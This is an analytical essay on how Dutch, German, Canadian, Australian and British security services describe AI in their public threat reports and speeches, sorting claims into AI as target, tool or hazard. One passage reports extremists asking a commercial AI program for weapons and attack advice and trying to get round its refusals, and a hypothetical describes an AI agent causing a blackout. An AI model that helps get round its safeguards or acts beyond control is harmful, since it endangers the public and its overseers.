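# What allied security services say about artificial intelligence in their public threat reports

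## What the services publish and how to read it

Security and intelligence agencies in many democracies regularly publish accounts of the dangers they see. These include long annual reports to parliament, speeches by agency heads, yearly outlooks on the wider world, and technical forecasts about hacking. Here, *public threat report* means any unclassified document in which such an agency describes threats. Artificial intelligence is now a regular subject of these reports, and the German report for 2025 has a separate heading for Islamists' use of it.

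The documents are worth reading because the services have access to intelligence that outside researchers lack. But the documents are easy to misread, because statute limits what each agency may look into, officials follow wording conventions that few outsiders know, and most of the evidence is unpublished.

### Who publishes, and who has to

Most of the agencies in this report are *security services*, which counter espionage, interference, sabotage and violent extremism at home. Germany's is the Bundesamt für Verfassungsschutz (BfV), the Federal Office for the Protection of the Constitution, which had 4,649 staff in 2025 and has no police powers. Australia's is the Australian Security Intelligence Organisation (ASIO), Canada's is the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS), and Britain's is MI5, formally the Security Service. The Dutch General Intelligence and Security Service (AIVD)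 does the same work but also gathers intelligence abroad and intercepts signals. The AIVD called that combination unique in the world in its annual report for 2025.

*Foreign intelligence services* study other countries. Germany's Bundesnachrichtendienst (BND) collects intelligence on them, while Australia's Office of National Intelligence (ONI) mainly assesses what other agencies have collected. *Cyber agencies*, such as Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ), defend networks and publish forecasts of what attackers will soon be able to do. They can describe an AI technique at length without knowing who uses it, whereas a security service usually starts with a person, a group or a foreign state.

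Some of these reports are required by law. In Germany, § 16 of the *Bundesverfassungsschutzgesetz* (1990), as published by the Bundesministerium der Justiz, requires the interior ministry to give the public a summary report at least once a year, including the BfV's budget and headcount. German law also provides for a yearly public hearing at which a parliamentary committee questions the heads of the BfV, the BND and the military security service. Dutch ministers must report publicly before 1 May on what the AIVD and its military counterpart, the MIVD, did in the previous calendar year, according to a text of the intelligence act on file with the Eerste Kamer, the upper house of parliament. Canadian law also requires a yearly report from CSIS.

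The speeches are voluntary. ASIO also has a statutory annual report, but its best-known publication is the Annual Threat Assessment, an address that Director-General Mike Burgess first gave in 2020 and gave for the seventh time in June 2026. Heads of ASIO rarely spoke outside closed briefings before 2020, according to *Many, varied audiences for ASIO's Annual Threat Assessment* (2026), published on The Strategist, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's commentary site. The director of CSIS began a similar series in November 2025. MI5's director general also gives a public speech, but the annual report required by the Security Service Act 1989 goes privately to ministers, and MI5 publishes no other.

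When the law requires a report, it sets when the report is published and a few of its contents, but it doesn't require any discussion of AI. People who give voluntary speeches are freer to choose the subject and timing, so speeches tend to be more current and more selective than the reports.

### Three claims about AI

An agency that mentions AI may be making any of three different claims. *AI as target* is the claim that foreign states try to obtain AI technology, data, chips or staff. *AI as tool*, which some writers call adversary misuse, is the claim that states, criminals or extremists use AI to do harm. *AI as hazard* is the claim that an AI system could cause harm through its own behaviour, with no adversary directing it. The extreme form of this hazard is *loss of control*, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop the system.

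A sentence about AI can be sorted by the adversary's role in it. The AI is a target if the adversary wants it, a tool if he is using it, and a hazard if there is no adversary. Some events belong under two headings. A spy may steal a model and then hack with it, or a criminal may release an *AI agent* (a system that carries out many-step tasks with little human direction) that does far more damage than he wanted.

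The AIVD has its own scheme for technology in general, which it describes as a crown jewel, a weapon and a shield. The crown jewel corresponds to the target and the weapon to the tool, while the shield is defence. The scheme has no category for technology that does damage by itself, and the services' mandates partly explain why.

### What the mandates leave room for

A Canadian power company might let an AI agent run its maintenance software, and the agent might black out a province while doing its assigned job in a way nobody foresaw. Would this be a matter for CSIS if no foreign state or extremist was involved?

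The Government of Canada's *Canadian Security Intelligence Service Act* (1985) has a closed definition of "threats to the security of Canada", with four parts:

- espionage or sabotage against Canada or detrimental to its interests, and activities in support of it;
- foreign-influenced activities that are detrimental to Canada's interests and are clandestine, deceptive or threatening to any person;
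- activities in support of serious violence for a political, religious or ideological objective;
- activities that aim to undermine the constitutional system by covert unlawful acts, or to overthrow it by violence.

CSIS's shorthand for these is espionage and sabotage, foreign interference, terrorism and violent extremism, and subversion. The blackout harms Canada's interests, but harm alone is not enough under any of the four. Sabotage requires someone to have caused the damage deliberately, foreign interference requires foreign involvement, and the other two require people with a violent or subversive aim. In the first hours, nobody would know that the blackout was an accident, so CSIS could investigate it as suspected sabotage. It would no longer have grounds to investigate once engineers found the cause.

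The same definition covers the other two claims. A foreign service that steals an AI chip design is committing espionage, and a foreign state that uses AI to deceive Canadian voters is engaged in deceptive foreign-influenced activity.

German law reaches a similar result by different means. The BfV collects information about *Bestrebungen*, roughly "efforts", against the democratic order or the security of the state, about intelligence activity for a foreign power, and about efforts that endanger Germany's foreign interests through violence or that oppose international understanding. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, the German parliament's research service, explains the term "efforts" in *Beobachtung durch das Bundesamt für Verfassungsschutz* (2022). It means politically determined, goal-directed conduct, normally in or for a group of at least two people. Conduct by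 someone acting alone also counts if it aims at violence or is capable of seriously damaging what the law protects.

The law does not require subjective intent, so a person whom others exploit for anti-constitutional ends can fall under it without realising it. I don't think it covers an AI accident, even one that badly impairs the state, because the definition still requires conduct by people that is directed against something the law protects.

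The BfV may also collect information only where it has "factual indications" of such efforts. The research service has said that conjecture, speculation and hypotheses without provable facts are not enough. Under § 16, the standard for the public report is slightly higher, and the indications must be sufficiently weighty. A warning about what future AI systems might do by themselves would be hard to justify under that standard.

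The Dutch AIVD has some room to consider threats that involve no enemy. It weighs threats against six national interests, including physical, economic and ecological security, and an accident can damage any of those as badly as an attack can. The Dutch services may also investigate threats to national security that are missing from the secret brief in which ministers set their priorities. One of the AIVD's six statutory tasks is to draw up threat and risk analyses, and its summary of that task does not mention an enemy. In practice, however, officials use the AIVD's "threat products" to decide how to protect politicians, journalists, scientists and others at risk. The AIVD also describes its main investigative task as research into *organisations and persons* that pose a threat.

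British law is looser, because the 1989 act gives MI5 the general function of protecting national security and lists espionage, terrorism and sabotage as particular cases. The head of MI5 can therefore discuss AI accidents more easily under the law than a German or Canadian counterpart can. In other countries, loss of control over AI fits better in a dedicated study than in the annual report.

### How sure the agency is

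Everyday words such as "probably" mean different things to different readers. Analysts therefore use *estimative language*, a fixed list of expressions that each stand for a range of probability. Britain's Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, an office that sets standards for analysts across government, publishes a list under the name "probability yardstick":

| Expression | Approximate probability |
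|---|---|
| Remote chance | 5% or less |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely, or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95% or more |

"Realistic possibility" means nearly even odds, though newcomers tend to read it as a polite term for something far-fetched. "May" and "could" are not on the yardstick and carry no probability. The yardstick also does not measure the quality of the evidence, since an analyst can judge an event likely on limited reporting. Other countries have their own scales, so the British percentage for "likely" may not apply when a Canadian report uses the word.

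Readers can sort the agencies' claims, many of which are not forecasts, into four strengths. The easiest to check is the *named case*. CSIS (2026), in its public report for 2025, described how the Handala Hack Team, a group that security firms link to Iranian intelligence, claimed in July 2025 to have hacked the broadcaster Iran International and then published a Canadian resident's identity documents. Because the report gives a group, a month and a victim, an outsider can look for corroboration.

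An *observed trend* describes things that have already happened, but with less detail for a reader to check. CSIS wrote that Chinese intelligence services had started posting job advertisements through cover companies on a growing number of sites, but it did not give a count or name the companies.

A *forecast* is a claim about the future, and it needs a clear deadline so that readers can check it. CSIS's judgement that Russia "is likely to continue engaging in hostile behaviour for the foreseeable future" has no deadline, so hardly anything could prove it wrong.

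The weakest kind of claim is a *general warning* about what is possible. For example, the AIVD says that generative AI lets people with limited technical knowledge automate a growing share of a cyberattack. This may well be true, and experiments can test it, but it is not evidence that a particular state has used AI this way.

In a sentence about AI in the Canadian report, CSIS wrote that Russian state-linked actors often hide behind proxies, who spread Moscow's messages unchanged or "generate their own versions" with the help of new technologies, including AI. An adversary is using the AI, so this is AI as tool. The legal basis is deceptive foreign-influenced activity. The sentence describes an observed trend, but rather loosely, because "often" applies to hiding behind proxies and "or" leaves open how many of those proxies generate anything. CSIS listed social media alongside AI as another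 powerful new technology, and gave no operation, model or audience figure. The sentence supports the claim that some Russian-linked proxies use AI to make propaganda, but not any claim about how much they make or whether Canadians believe it.

### What the reader cannot see

Secrecy is the most obvious limit. Dan Rogers, the director of CSIS, acknowledged in his foreword that the service is often limited in what it can say publicly. A vague sentence may therefore rest on an intercepted conversation or on a newspaper article, and an outside reader cannot tell which. The BfV gets a considerable part of its information from open sources, so a newspaper article is a realistic possibility. Parliamentary committees and review bodies can see material that the public cannot, which gives some protection against invented claims, but they do not check every sentence.

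The agencies also use their public statements to influence their audiences. According to The Strategist, Burgess used his 2026 speech to warn foreign spies that ASIO knew about their activities, answer critics of how it divides its resources, reassure the public and advertise for recruits. In the foreword to the Bundesministerium des Innern's *Verfassungsschutzbericht 2025*, the interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt, argued for more staff, better technology and stronger powers for the BfV. The AIVD made the case for a new intelligence law, and Rogers described his service's new funding and the government's 2% savings target for it.

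An agency's interest in funding doesn't make its claims about AI false, since an agency facing a real threat would ask for money too. But the incentive to stress a threat is strongest when a claim is hardest to check, so general warnings deserve less weight than named cases.

In Germany, publishing a threat report is a countermeasure. The interior ministry explains that naming an extremist organisation hampers its propaganda and fundraising, and the organisation ordinarily loses its tax privileges, at least initially. A report with that function has no obvious place for an AI company or a misbehaving model.

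The annual reports also lag behind events. CSIS published its report on 2025 in March 2026, when anything it had observed in January 2025 was fourteen months old. The German report covers the calendar year too, with occasional exceptions for important later events. In December 2026, the latest annual reports from the Netherlands, Germany and Canada are therefore mainly accounts of 2025. AI changes a lot in a year, so a report that was entirely right about the tools adversaries had then could still give a poor picture of the ones they have now.

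What the reports leave out is harder to interpret than what they say. The German interior ministry states that its report does not list every group of concern, and the Dutch ministers' instructions to their services are secret. If a counter-espionage service never mentions theft from AI companies, the omission is mildly informative, because the service works on espionage and has every reason to warn the firms. Its not mentioning AI accidents would be almost uninformative, since it may have no mandate to study them or may have a classified paper that it does not intend to publish.

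## Statutory annual reports of the Netherlands, Germany and Canada

AI takes up little room in the annual reports that Dutch, German and Canadian law require. The AIVD's report for 2025 has six short passages about AI in more than seventy pages. The German report, in which the Bundesministerium des Innern publishes the BfV's findings, has about a page on Islamists who use AI. Its long chapter on espionage, cyberattacks and foreign influence has only a few sentences about AI, two of which mention it in brackets. CSIS mentions AI in connection with Russian propaganda and lists it with quantum computing and biotechnology as a sensitive technology.

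Most of these passages are about AI as a tool. Two claims are more concrete than the others. The Dutch services say that Russian hackers already automate some of their work with AI, and the BfV cites a specific issue of a jihadist magazine that reviewed AI models for its readers. The rest are mostly general warnings, or trends described without an example.

### Hacking

The AIVD's claims about AI in cyberattacks get stronger as its report goes on. In the opening chapter, it warns in general terms about automated attacks by people with limited skills. In the chapter on cyber threats, it says that AI is considerably speeding up the development of new attack tools and methods. This second claim is about the present, but the AIVD doesn't name a tool or an attacker, or give a date.

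The third claim, in the chapter on Russia, is the one to take most seriously. The AIVD and the MIVD observe that Russia's capacity for cyberattacks is growing and that its hackers can work at a high tempo. They attribute this tempo partly to the hackers' ability to automate some of their attacks, "also by means of AI". This is good evidence that Russian hackers use AI for something. But AI is only one of their means of automation, and automation is only one reason for their speed, so it is unclear whether they would be much slower without AI.

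Attackers were automating their work long before generative AI. The BfV describes a campaign in which APT 28, a hacking group that belongs to Russia's military intelligence service, has for several years used software to try huge numbers of passwords until one opens an account. A simple program can do this all night against thousands of accounts, so a fast, large attack is not in itself a sign of AI.

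In the Dutch report, the AIVD describes two Russian hacking operations without mentioning AI. In May 2025 the AIVD and MIVD exposed a Russian group they call LAUNDRY BEAR, which had stolen the work contact details of Dutch police staff. They also found a Russian campaign against the Signal and WhatsApp accounts of officials and soldiers around the world, which got into the accounts of several Dutch government employees. The AIVD does mention chatbots when it describes how state hackers take over messaging accounts, but there the attackers pretend to be the app's chatbot, tell the victim to log in again and ask for a code, which a person can do with a prepared message.

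The AIVD also reports more incidents in which attackers used flaws unknown to the software's maker, and says attackers are exploiting such flaws faster. In the summer of 2025, for example, attackers used unknown flaws in Citrix NetScaler, a product that helps staff work from home, to attack the Dutch public prosecution service, among others. The AIVD does not connect either trend with its statement about AI and new attack tools.

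Germany's report has even less about AI. The BfV attributes the growing complexity of attacks on Germany to the spread of digital technology, modern technical developments "(e.g. based on AI)", and a new division of labour between states and the companies they hire. It then describes seven named hacking groups from Russia, China, Iran and North Korea over several pages without mentioning AI again.

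The BfV gives more ordinary explanations for the hackers' success. A Chinese law in force since 2021 gives China's state hackers quick access to software flaws before anyone has fixed them, and these hackers also hide behind hijacked home routers and other household devices. Russian hackers send people at politically connected organisations an invitation to a video conference, with a link that gives the hackers access to the victim's Microsoft account. Iranian hackers put a lot of effort into deceiving individual targets. A language model could help with much of this, for instance by writing a convincing invitation in German, but the BfV doesn't claim that one did.

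This omission is weak evidence that the hackers did not use AI. A security service usually sees what reaches the victim, and emails or malicious code written by a model can look just like those written by a Russian officer. The Dutch sentence about Russian hackers could rest on stronger evidence, such as a seized computer, or only on an inference from how fast they work, which would be much weaker.

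### Whether defenders gain as much

The AIVD says that generative AI can automate a growing part of defence against cyber threats in general, and it says almost the same about attack. Defence is the "shield" in its scheme for technology. The AIVD also says that it wants to adopt relevant technologies early itself and has set up a Chief Science & Technology Office to steer this, but it does not say in that passage which AI systems it uses, if any.

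The report does not directly answer the important question of which side gains more if both can automate more. The AIVD does call the contest unequal, but on the grounds that defenders face states that operate under different legal rules.

It also quotes the Netherlands' national cyber assessment for 2025, to which it contributed. The assessment argues that defence need not become more complex even though threats may be getting more complex, because many incidents happen where an organisation has neglected basic digital hygiene. It therefore advises the average organisation to start with the basics and not fixate on the complicated threats.

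This advice is sensible, and it suggests that AI is no reason to abandon existing defences. If a company has installed its updates and protected its accounts properly, an attacker with a language model can't use the easy ways in. But automation also makes neglect more dangerous. A small firm with an outdated server may have been safe for years because no hacker had time to look at it, but a hacker who can search every firm's systems at once doesn't have to choose between them. The AIVD says that attackers can increasingly search for flaws systematically and attack several targets at the same time.

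### Islamists' use of AI

The German chapter on Islamism covers AI in more detail than any other part of the three reports. AI is one of six topics that the BfV picked out there for the year. The BfV says that various Islamist actors already use AI in many ways. They make striking propaganda images and videos with little effort, including deepfakes (AI-generated or AI-altered images or videos of real people), which became harder to recognise as fake during 2025. They also make animations and cartoons to reach young people, and often choose subjects that play on social tensions, inequality and feelings of being under threat.

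This is an observed trend, and it is believable because anyone with a phone can now make such pictures. The BfV does not report how many there were or estimate how many people saw them.

The passage on recruitment is more alarming and harder to interpret. The BfV sees a great danger in chatbots that "can" contact individuals on social media and messaging services and lead them towards Islamist ideas. It then describes, in the present tense and using the word "often", how the chatbot finds shared interests, builds a personal relationship and eventually recommends specific actions. This wording suggests that the BfV has seen it happen many times, but the passage names no chatbot, platform or recruit. It is unclear whether the BfV is summarising real cases or describing what the technology allows.

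In the same chapter's section on online radicalisation, however, the BfV says that young jihadists are generally not passive victims of recruiters. They look for contacts and material themselves, and often radicalise within weeks or months. This suggests that jihadist groups may not need a chatbot that approaches strangers, though a teenager looking for like-minded company might still welcome one that answers at any hour.

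The named case is better documented. In June 2025 the official media office of Islamic State Khorasan Province, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, published the 46th issue of its English-language magazine, *Voice of Khurasan*. One article called on readers to engage with AI and compared the advantages and drawbacks of several models, including ChatGPT and Brave Leo, an assistant built into a web browser.

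The article shows that the group's propagandists were interested in AI and wanted their supporters to learn about it. The BfV regards this branch as especially relevant to Germany's security because it aims propaganda at Europe and threatened Germany with attacks several times in 2025. The BfV adds that Islamic State has long used AI in its propaganda work, including for design, recruitment and getting around deletions. It does not explain how AI helps get around deletions. Platforms often catch banned videos by comparing uploads with known copies, so AI may help by making it easy to produce versions that no longer match.

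None of this shows that AI has led to violence. The BfV describes four attacks in Germany in 2025 that it links to Islamist motives, and it does not mention AI in its account of any of them. One attacker drove a car into a trade union event in Munich, killing two people and injuring 44, and the other three used knives. The BfV's estimate of the number of violence-oriented Islamists fell from 9,540 in 2024 to 9,110 in 2025, while its estimate of all Islamists rose slightly, from 28,280 to 28,645. These figures suggest that there had not yet been a large rise in violent followers alongside the new tools, but they are much too crude to measure the effect of AI propaganda, which might show up years later or in a handful of people.

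The AIVD was watching a similar jihadist scene in the Netherlands. People under 24 now make up a third of the jihadists it investigates, and it describes social media platforms on which young jihadists post, manage and pass on propaganda on a large scale. Yet its chapter on extremism does not mention AI. Dutch teenagers can read an English-language magazine as easily as German ones can, so a difference in the threat is unlikely to explain why the two reports differ.

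The difference more likely arises because the two services write for different purposes. The AIVD builds its section on jihadism around people it acted on, such as the nineteen about whom it sent official reports to its partners. It suspected eleven of them of imminent violence. The BfV has to inform the public about extremist movements, and a large part of that is describing their propaganda. For the same reason, the German headings are not evidence that Islamists use AI more than other extremists do. The chapters on right-wing and left-wing extremism have no heading for AI, but the interior minister calls right-wing extremism the greatest threat to Germany's democratic order, and extremists of any ideology can use AI to make propaganda pictures.

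### Disinformation and intimidation by states

All three services connect AI with disinformation, but they differ in how firmly they state the connection. The BfV says that the people behind disinformation campaigns use deepfakes to produce believable pictures and sound. The CSIS sentence about proxies generating their own versions of Moscow's messages also describes something that is happening, though loosely. The AIVD, more cautiously, says only that the increasing use of AI "can help" Russia improve the quality and volume of its campaigns.

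The German report describes a Russian campaign called STORM-1516, in which the organisers publish false articles and videos, often on websites that imitate real news outlets, and influencers with large followings pass them on. The campaign was active around the 2025 federal election, and the German government formally attributed it to Russia that December. The BfV does not say whether the organisers made any of the videos with AI. It says much more about the fake websites and the influencers, which the campaign needs to reach an audience even when AI makes false videos cheaper to produce.

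This may be why the BfV is fairly unimpressed with the results. It says such operations aim at the widest possible public, "though often without success", and mostly catch on among people at the political fringes. If limited reach holds a campaign back, ten times as many fake articles might achieve little. Better fakes could still matter in a single case, such as a forged recording of a candidate released the day before a vote.

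The AIVD describes a Russian method in the Netherlands that needs little technology. Demonstrations take place with messages that suit Moscow, and Russian state media and social media accounts then exaggerate their size and importance. The intended audience is often in Russia, where viewers may conclude that many people in the West oppose military aid to Ukraine. An AI image generator could produce fake pictures of a large protest, but the AIVD doesn't report that anyone has done this.

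The BfV also includes AI in its list of methods that foreign governments use against exiles and dissidents in Germany. The full entry is "intimidation (also digital, including the use of AI)". The BfV names no victim or government and does not describe how AI was used. It is more specific about some other methods in the same chapter. On the withholding of consular services, for example, it cites a Belarusian decree of September 2023 that stopped embassies from renewing passports, so Belarusians abroad now have to apply in person in Belarus, which they may have fled. Without similar detail, the AI entry is very weak evidence that foreign governments use AI in this way.

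Among these passages, only the BfV's outlook makes a clear forecast about AI. The BfV expects Russia to go on manipulating information aggressively, and says that deepfakes and the AI-assisted production of content and attack tools "will gain in importance". This is very likely right, but the forecast has no deadline and no measure of importance. The BfV also thinks that advances in AI and quantum computing will probably make disinformation and foreign influence more dangerous in general. The mention of quantum computing is odd, because security agencies mainly worry that quantum computers could break encryption, and the BfV doesn't explain how they would help a propagandist.

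### AI as something to acquire

The BfV names AI as a technology that China wants. It describes a Chinese state-run system for bringing foreign technology and expertise to China so that the country can lead the world in technology by 2049. It says the system also gives China's armed forces and arms industry access to technology in five fields: AI, quantum technology, biotechnology, hypersonics and surveillance technology.

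Much of this acquisition is legal. Chinese companies buy German firms or form joint ventures with them, and Chinese and German research institutes work together. The BfV is especially concerned about visiting researchers. The Chinese state can offer them money and careers, hold them to the terms of a state scholarship, or put political or intelligence pressure on them. Suppose a Chinese doctoral student spends four years in a German machine-learning group, then goes home to a laboratory that also works for the army. She has taken only what she learned and quite possibly broken no law, so a counter-espionage service can warn her university, but there may be no grounds for an arrest.

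Germany bans the export to China of goods with both civilian and military uses if they are meant for the military, but the BfV says that there are no other export restrictions on China and that EU rules do not yet cover many such goods. It lists satellite technology and maritime high technology, but not AI, as the current priorities of China's military procurement in Germany. The case it calls the most serious Chinese espionage yet found in Germany concerned dissidents and the European Parliament. A court in Dresden sentenced an assistant to a member of that parliament to four years and nine months in prison for it in September 2025. The German passages on China therefore support the claim that China wants AI know-how and passes it to the military, but they contain no example of anyone stealing it from a German company.

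The AIVD's "crown jewels" are the unique knowledge and technology of Dutch companies, universities and government bodies. The AIVD doesn't mention AI in that passage, and its examples of Dutch expertise elsewhere are semiconductors and quantum technology. This makes sense because the most sought-after Dutch technology is used to make chips. An AI developer in another country may depend on those chips, so the Netherlands could be an important target in the competition over AI without having a leading AI company of its own. The AIVD doesn't say this, and it is only an inference from the agency's examples.

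The report claims that the better the Netherlands and the EU block legal but unwanted acquisition of such knowledge, the more foreign states turn to covert methods. If this is right, espionage could rise after new export controls or investment rules because the rules had closed the easier route, so the rise would not show that they had failed. It would also mean that a government that tightens the rules should expect more work for its counter-espionage service.

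In its chapter on China, the AIVD discusses DeepSeek, a Chinese AI model that surprised the world by matching the most advanced Western models even though its makers used less advanced chips. The AIVD concludes that China can achieve remarkable things even though it lags in making the best chips. The passage appears under a heading about obtaining sensitive knowledge and technology, but the AIVD doesn't say that DeepSeek's makers took either from others, and it says in the same section that China develops much of its knowledge through its own high-quality research.

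DeepSeek can be read as evidence that chip controls are futile, because Chinese developers managed without the best chips, or that the controls held China back, because those developers might have done better with them. The AIVD does not take a side, and a single model is hardly enough evidence to settle the question.

The AIVD and the BfV differ on how well their countries' researchers understand the danger. The AIVD found that awareness at high-tech companies and leading research institutions in 2025 was often adequate or good, and better than in earlier years. But these organisations struggle to decide which knowledge to protect, and some respond with broad measures that are too expensive to carry out. The BfV says that German research institutions often lack sufficient awareness of the problem. An AI laboratory in Munich may therefore need a warning, while one in Eindhoven may need help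 deciding whether its model, its training data or its staff's know-how matters most.

These passages mention no AI thefts, but that is only slightly reassuring because the services admit that they miss a lot. The AIVD thinks the Netherlands and its allies probably detect and stop only a small part of China's cyberattacks in time. The Chinese group Salt Typhoon went unnoticed in telecommunications networks for almost two years. If hackers copied a company's model in 2025, the theft might not have been discovered in time for that year's report.

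### AI that causes harm by itself

The AIVD does not discuss AI as a source of accidents in any of its threat chapters, and neither does the BfV in its passages on cyberattacks and sabotage. This fits the limits of their mandates, and CSIS has little reason to discuss such accidents either.

The closest example of a tool getting out of its user's control is in a remark by the BfV about sabotage. The BfV says that spies may put malicious software into an energy company's network only to gather information, but that the software could cut off the supply without their intending it. An adversary would have planted the software, but the harm would still be an accident. The BfV mentions only ordinary malicious software, but an AI agent used by the spies could cause the same kind of accident on a larger scale, because they would have left more of the decisions to it.

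The BfV also says that Russia makes its sabotage hard for outsiders to distinguish from extremist attacks, crimes or accidents. That would complicate the investigation of a real AI accident. If an AI system shut down a German railway line, officials would have good reason to suspect Russia first.

### What changed, and what the services count

These reports often compare the current year with earlier ones. The AIVD sent 93 official reports to its partners in 2025, twenty more than in 2024. It also produced 108 assessments for the protection of people, places and events, over 50% more than the year before. In 2024 it noted that more countries were running offensive cyber programmes, and in 2025 it concluded that the threat from these programmes was greater than it had thought. The BfV gives three years of membership estimates for Islamist organisations, but says there are no reliable figures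 for some, such as Islamic State and al-Qaida.

The reports contain nothing like this for AI. The services describe change with phrases such as "a growing part" of an attack, "increasing use" in disinformation, or fakes that are "ever harder" to recognise. These phrases show the direction of change but give no starting point or rate. A reader can compare the 2025 edition with the next one to see whether the wording has become stronger. Stronger wording could mean that adversaries use AI more, that the services have become better at noticing it, or that AI has become a more fashionable subject.

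Even a rough count would help. The AIVD could report how many of the state cyberattacks it investigated showed clear signs of AI, and in how many it could not tell. If two out of sixty showed clear signs and fifty were unclear, readers would know that the evidence was thin and could compare the figures with the following year's. Adopting the BfV's habit of writing "no reliable figures" would also help, because it would separate measured trends from impressions.

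| Report for 2025 | AI as target | AI as tool | AI as hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIVD | No theft of AI; DeepSeek as an example of China's progress | Russian hackers automate some attacks partly with AI (observed trend); AI can improve Russian disinformation (general warning) | Absent from the threat chapters |
| Bundesministerium des Innern | AI among the technologies that reach China's military (observed trend) | Jihadist magazine on AI models (named case); deepfakes (observed trend); growing importance for Russia (forecast) | Absent from the passages on cyberattacks and sabotage |
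| CSIS | AI as a sensitive technology (general warning) | Russian-linked proxies generate messages (observed trend) | Outside the legal definition of a threat if no adversary is involved |

A yearly accountability report is most useful for showing how an agency used its powers. CSIS reports that in 2025 it obtained 100 warrants, took 16 measures to reduce threats, and screened 1,106 foreign investments for national security concerns. Parliament can use such figures to question whether the service is doing too much or too little. But CSIS doesn't break the investment total down by technology, so it doesn't show how many of the investments involved Canadian AI companies. The report's month-by-month list of the year's main security events includes arrests, trials, new terrorist listings and a warning to technology start-ups about international pitch competitions, but nothing specifically about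 AI.

AI is easy to overlook in these reports because the services arrange them by adversary and type of threat, as their legal powers are arranged. If APT 28 breaks into a ministry, the BfV will record a Russian cyberattack under the same heading whether an officer or a language model wrote the code. AI would stand out only if it created a new kind of offender or offence, and in 2025 it mostly helped existing offenders commit the same offences faster.

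## Annual speeches by the heads of ASIO, MI5 and CSIS

Mike Burgess of ASIO, Ken McCallum of MI5 and Dan Rogers of CSIS have all voluntarily spoken about AI in public since 2024. Burgess and McCallum have each said that extremists or would-be attackers were consulting AI about violence, which goes beyond the uses for propaganda and recruitment that the BfV describes.

A speech is more personal than an annual report, and its wording sometimes shows whether the speaker is giving a personal opinion or the service's assessment. Burgess (2024) told Australia's National Press Club in April that "the way I see it", AI was equal parts hype, opportunity and threat (HOT). He later spoke for the whole service when he said that "ASIO assesses" that AI will allow a step change in what adversaries can do.

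Directors write these speeches partly for journalists, who can easily change the meaning of a line. The New Daily's *‘Consider yourself warned’* (2025) used a phrase from Burgess's 2025 speech as the headline for a story about extremism, but he had addressed those words to foreign spies who target AUKUS, the defence pact under which Australia is to get nuclear-powered submarines. The story also opened by saying that AI-fuelled algorithms make extremist material easier to find, while Burgess had said this would happen if technology stayed on its current path.

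### ASIO from 2024 to 2026

Burgess said much more about AI at the Press Club than in any of his three Annual Threat Assessments from these years.

| Speech | Espionage | Disinformation | Radicalisation and violence | Sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat Assessment, 28 February 2024 | No AI | No AI | No AI | No AI |
| Press Club, 24 April 2024 | More spying, more personal approaches, more reason to steal AI technology | More numerous and more credible campaigns | Extremists abroad ask an AI program about weapons and attacks | AI helps adversaries target weak points in infrastructure |
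| Threat Assessment, 19 February 2025 | AI will help foreign spies | AI will enable deepfakes and false narratives | Algorithms will bring extremist material to adolescents | No AI |
| Threat Assessment, 24 June 2026 | No AI | No AI | No AI | No AI |

The main case in Burgess's *ASIO Annual Threat Assessment 2024* (2024) was a team of foreign spies whose priority target was Australia. They searched professional networking sites for Australians with access to secrets and, using names such as Sophy and Ben, offered them paid consulting work. This was easy to do at scale, with hundreds of friend requests a day. Burgess advised Australians to be suspicious of copy-and-paste messages, unexpected requests and offers that were too good to be true.

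Eight weeks later he told the Press Club that AI would probably let spies replace the team's generic pitch with ones tailored to each target. If he is right, part of his advice from February will stop working, because a message that shows real knowledge of someone's career could still come from a spy. The target would have to judge the offer itself, asking why a client would pay thousands of dollars for a report or want to meet abroad.

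Burgess said at the Press Club that ASIO had itself used AI for a number of years, for example to find patterns in large amounts of data. ASIO was therefore already familiar with AI at the time of the Threat Assessment eight weeks earlier, so readers can infer very little about its views from a Threat Assessment that leaves AI out.

The most concrete claim in the April speech was that ASIO knew of extremists outside Australia who were asking a commercial AI program for advice on building weapons and planning attacks. When the program refused, they tried to get around its safeguards. This observed trend shows that some extremists wanted such help. But Burgess didn't name the group or the program, or say how many people were involved or whether any of them got a useful answer. Someone who asks a chatbot for bomb-making instructions and gets a refusal or a wrong recipe is no more dangerous than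 before, though the request gives investigators a good reason to look at him.

Burgess also forecast that states would have more reason to steal information about rivals' AI technology and to harvest personal data to develop their own systems. A Chinese or Russian service might then want an Australian health insurer's records to train AI as well as to find people to blackmail. Burgess gave no example of either kind of theft and did not say when to expect one.

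In his Press Club speech, Burgess said there was a yawning gap between what AI could do and what its promoters claimed, and that much of what they called AI wasn't AI at all. Since he included these caveats, he probably wasn't only trying to frighten people.

In *ASIO Annual Threat Assessment 2025*, Burgess (2025) declassified parts of ASIO's security outlook to 2030 and discussed each of the seven kinds of threat that the law lets ASIO investigate. Three of them (espionage, foreign interference and politically motivated violence) were already "flashing red", and ASIO expected that three more could join them within five years. Burgess raised AI under espionage and foreign interference, saying it would help foreign services exploit the growing pools of personal data online and would enable disinformation and deepfakes that erode trust in institutions.

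His other mention of AI was in a long passage about young extremists. ASIO's review of its counter-terrorism cases since 2013 had found that minors were typically 15 when the agency first investigated them, and that about 85% were male. Burgess said that by 2030 a generation that grew up online would be at the age when people are vulnerable to radicalisation, and that AI-fuelled algorithms would make it easier for extremist material to reach them.

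This claim only partly fits the category of AI as a tool. Extremists make the material, but a social media company's software chooses who sees it, and the company wants the teenager's attention, not to radicalise him. Much of the harm would come from a system working as its owner intended, so this is the closest Burgess came to describing AI as a hazard. Platforms were using machine learning to choose what people see long before ChatGPT was released.

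No case in the 2025 speech supports the statements about AI. Burgess described a foreign service's plan to lure an activist abroad and arrange an "accident", and a 12-year-old neo-Nazi overseas who told ASIO's covert online officers about a planned school shooting. He did not mention AI in either story or in the passage on sabotage, even though he said that sabotage by hacking worried ASIO more than physical sabotage, and the Dutch services say AI is already used in hacking.

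To show that ASIO's forecasts could be trusted, Burgess listed several earlier ones that he said had come true, including the growth of racist extremism and the radicalisation of young Australians. None of the forecasts he listed was about AI. He admitted that ASIO's forecasts are not always right but didn't list any that had failed, so nobody can work out a success rate from his list.

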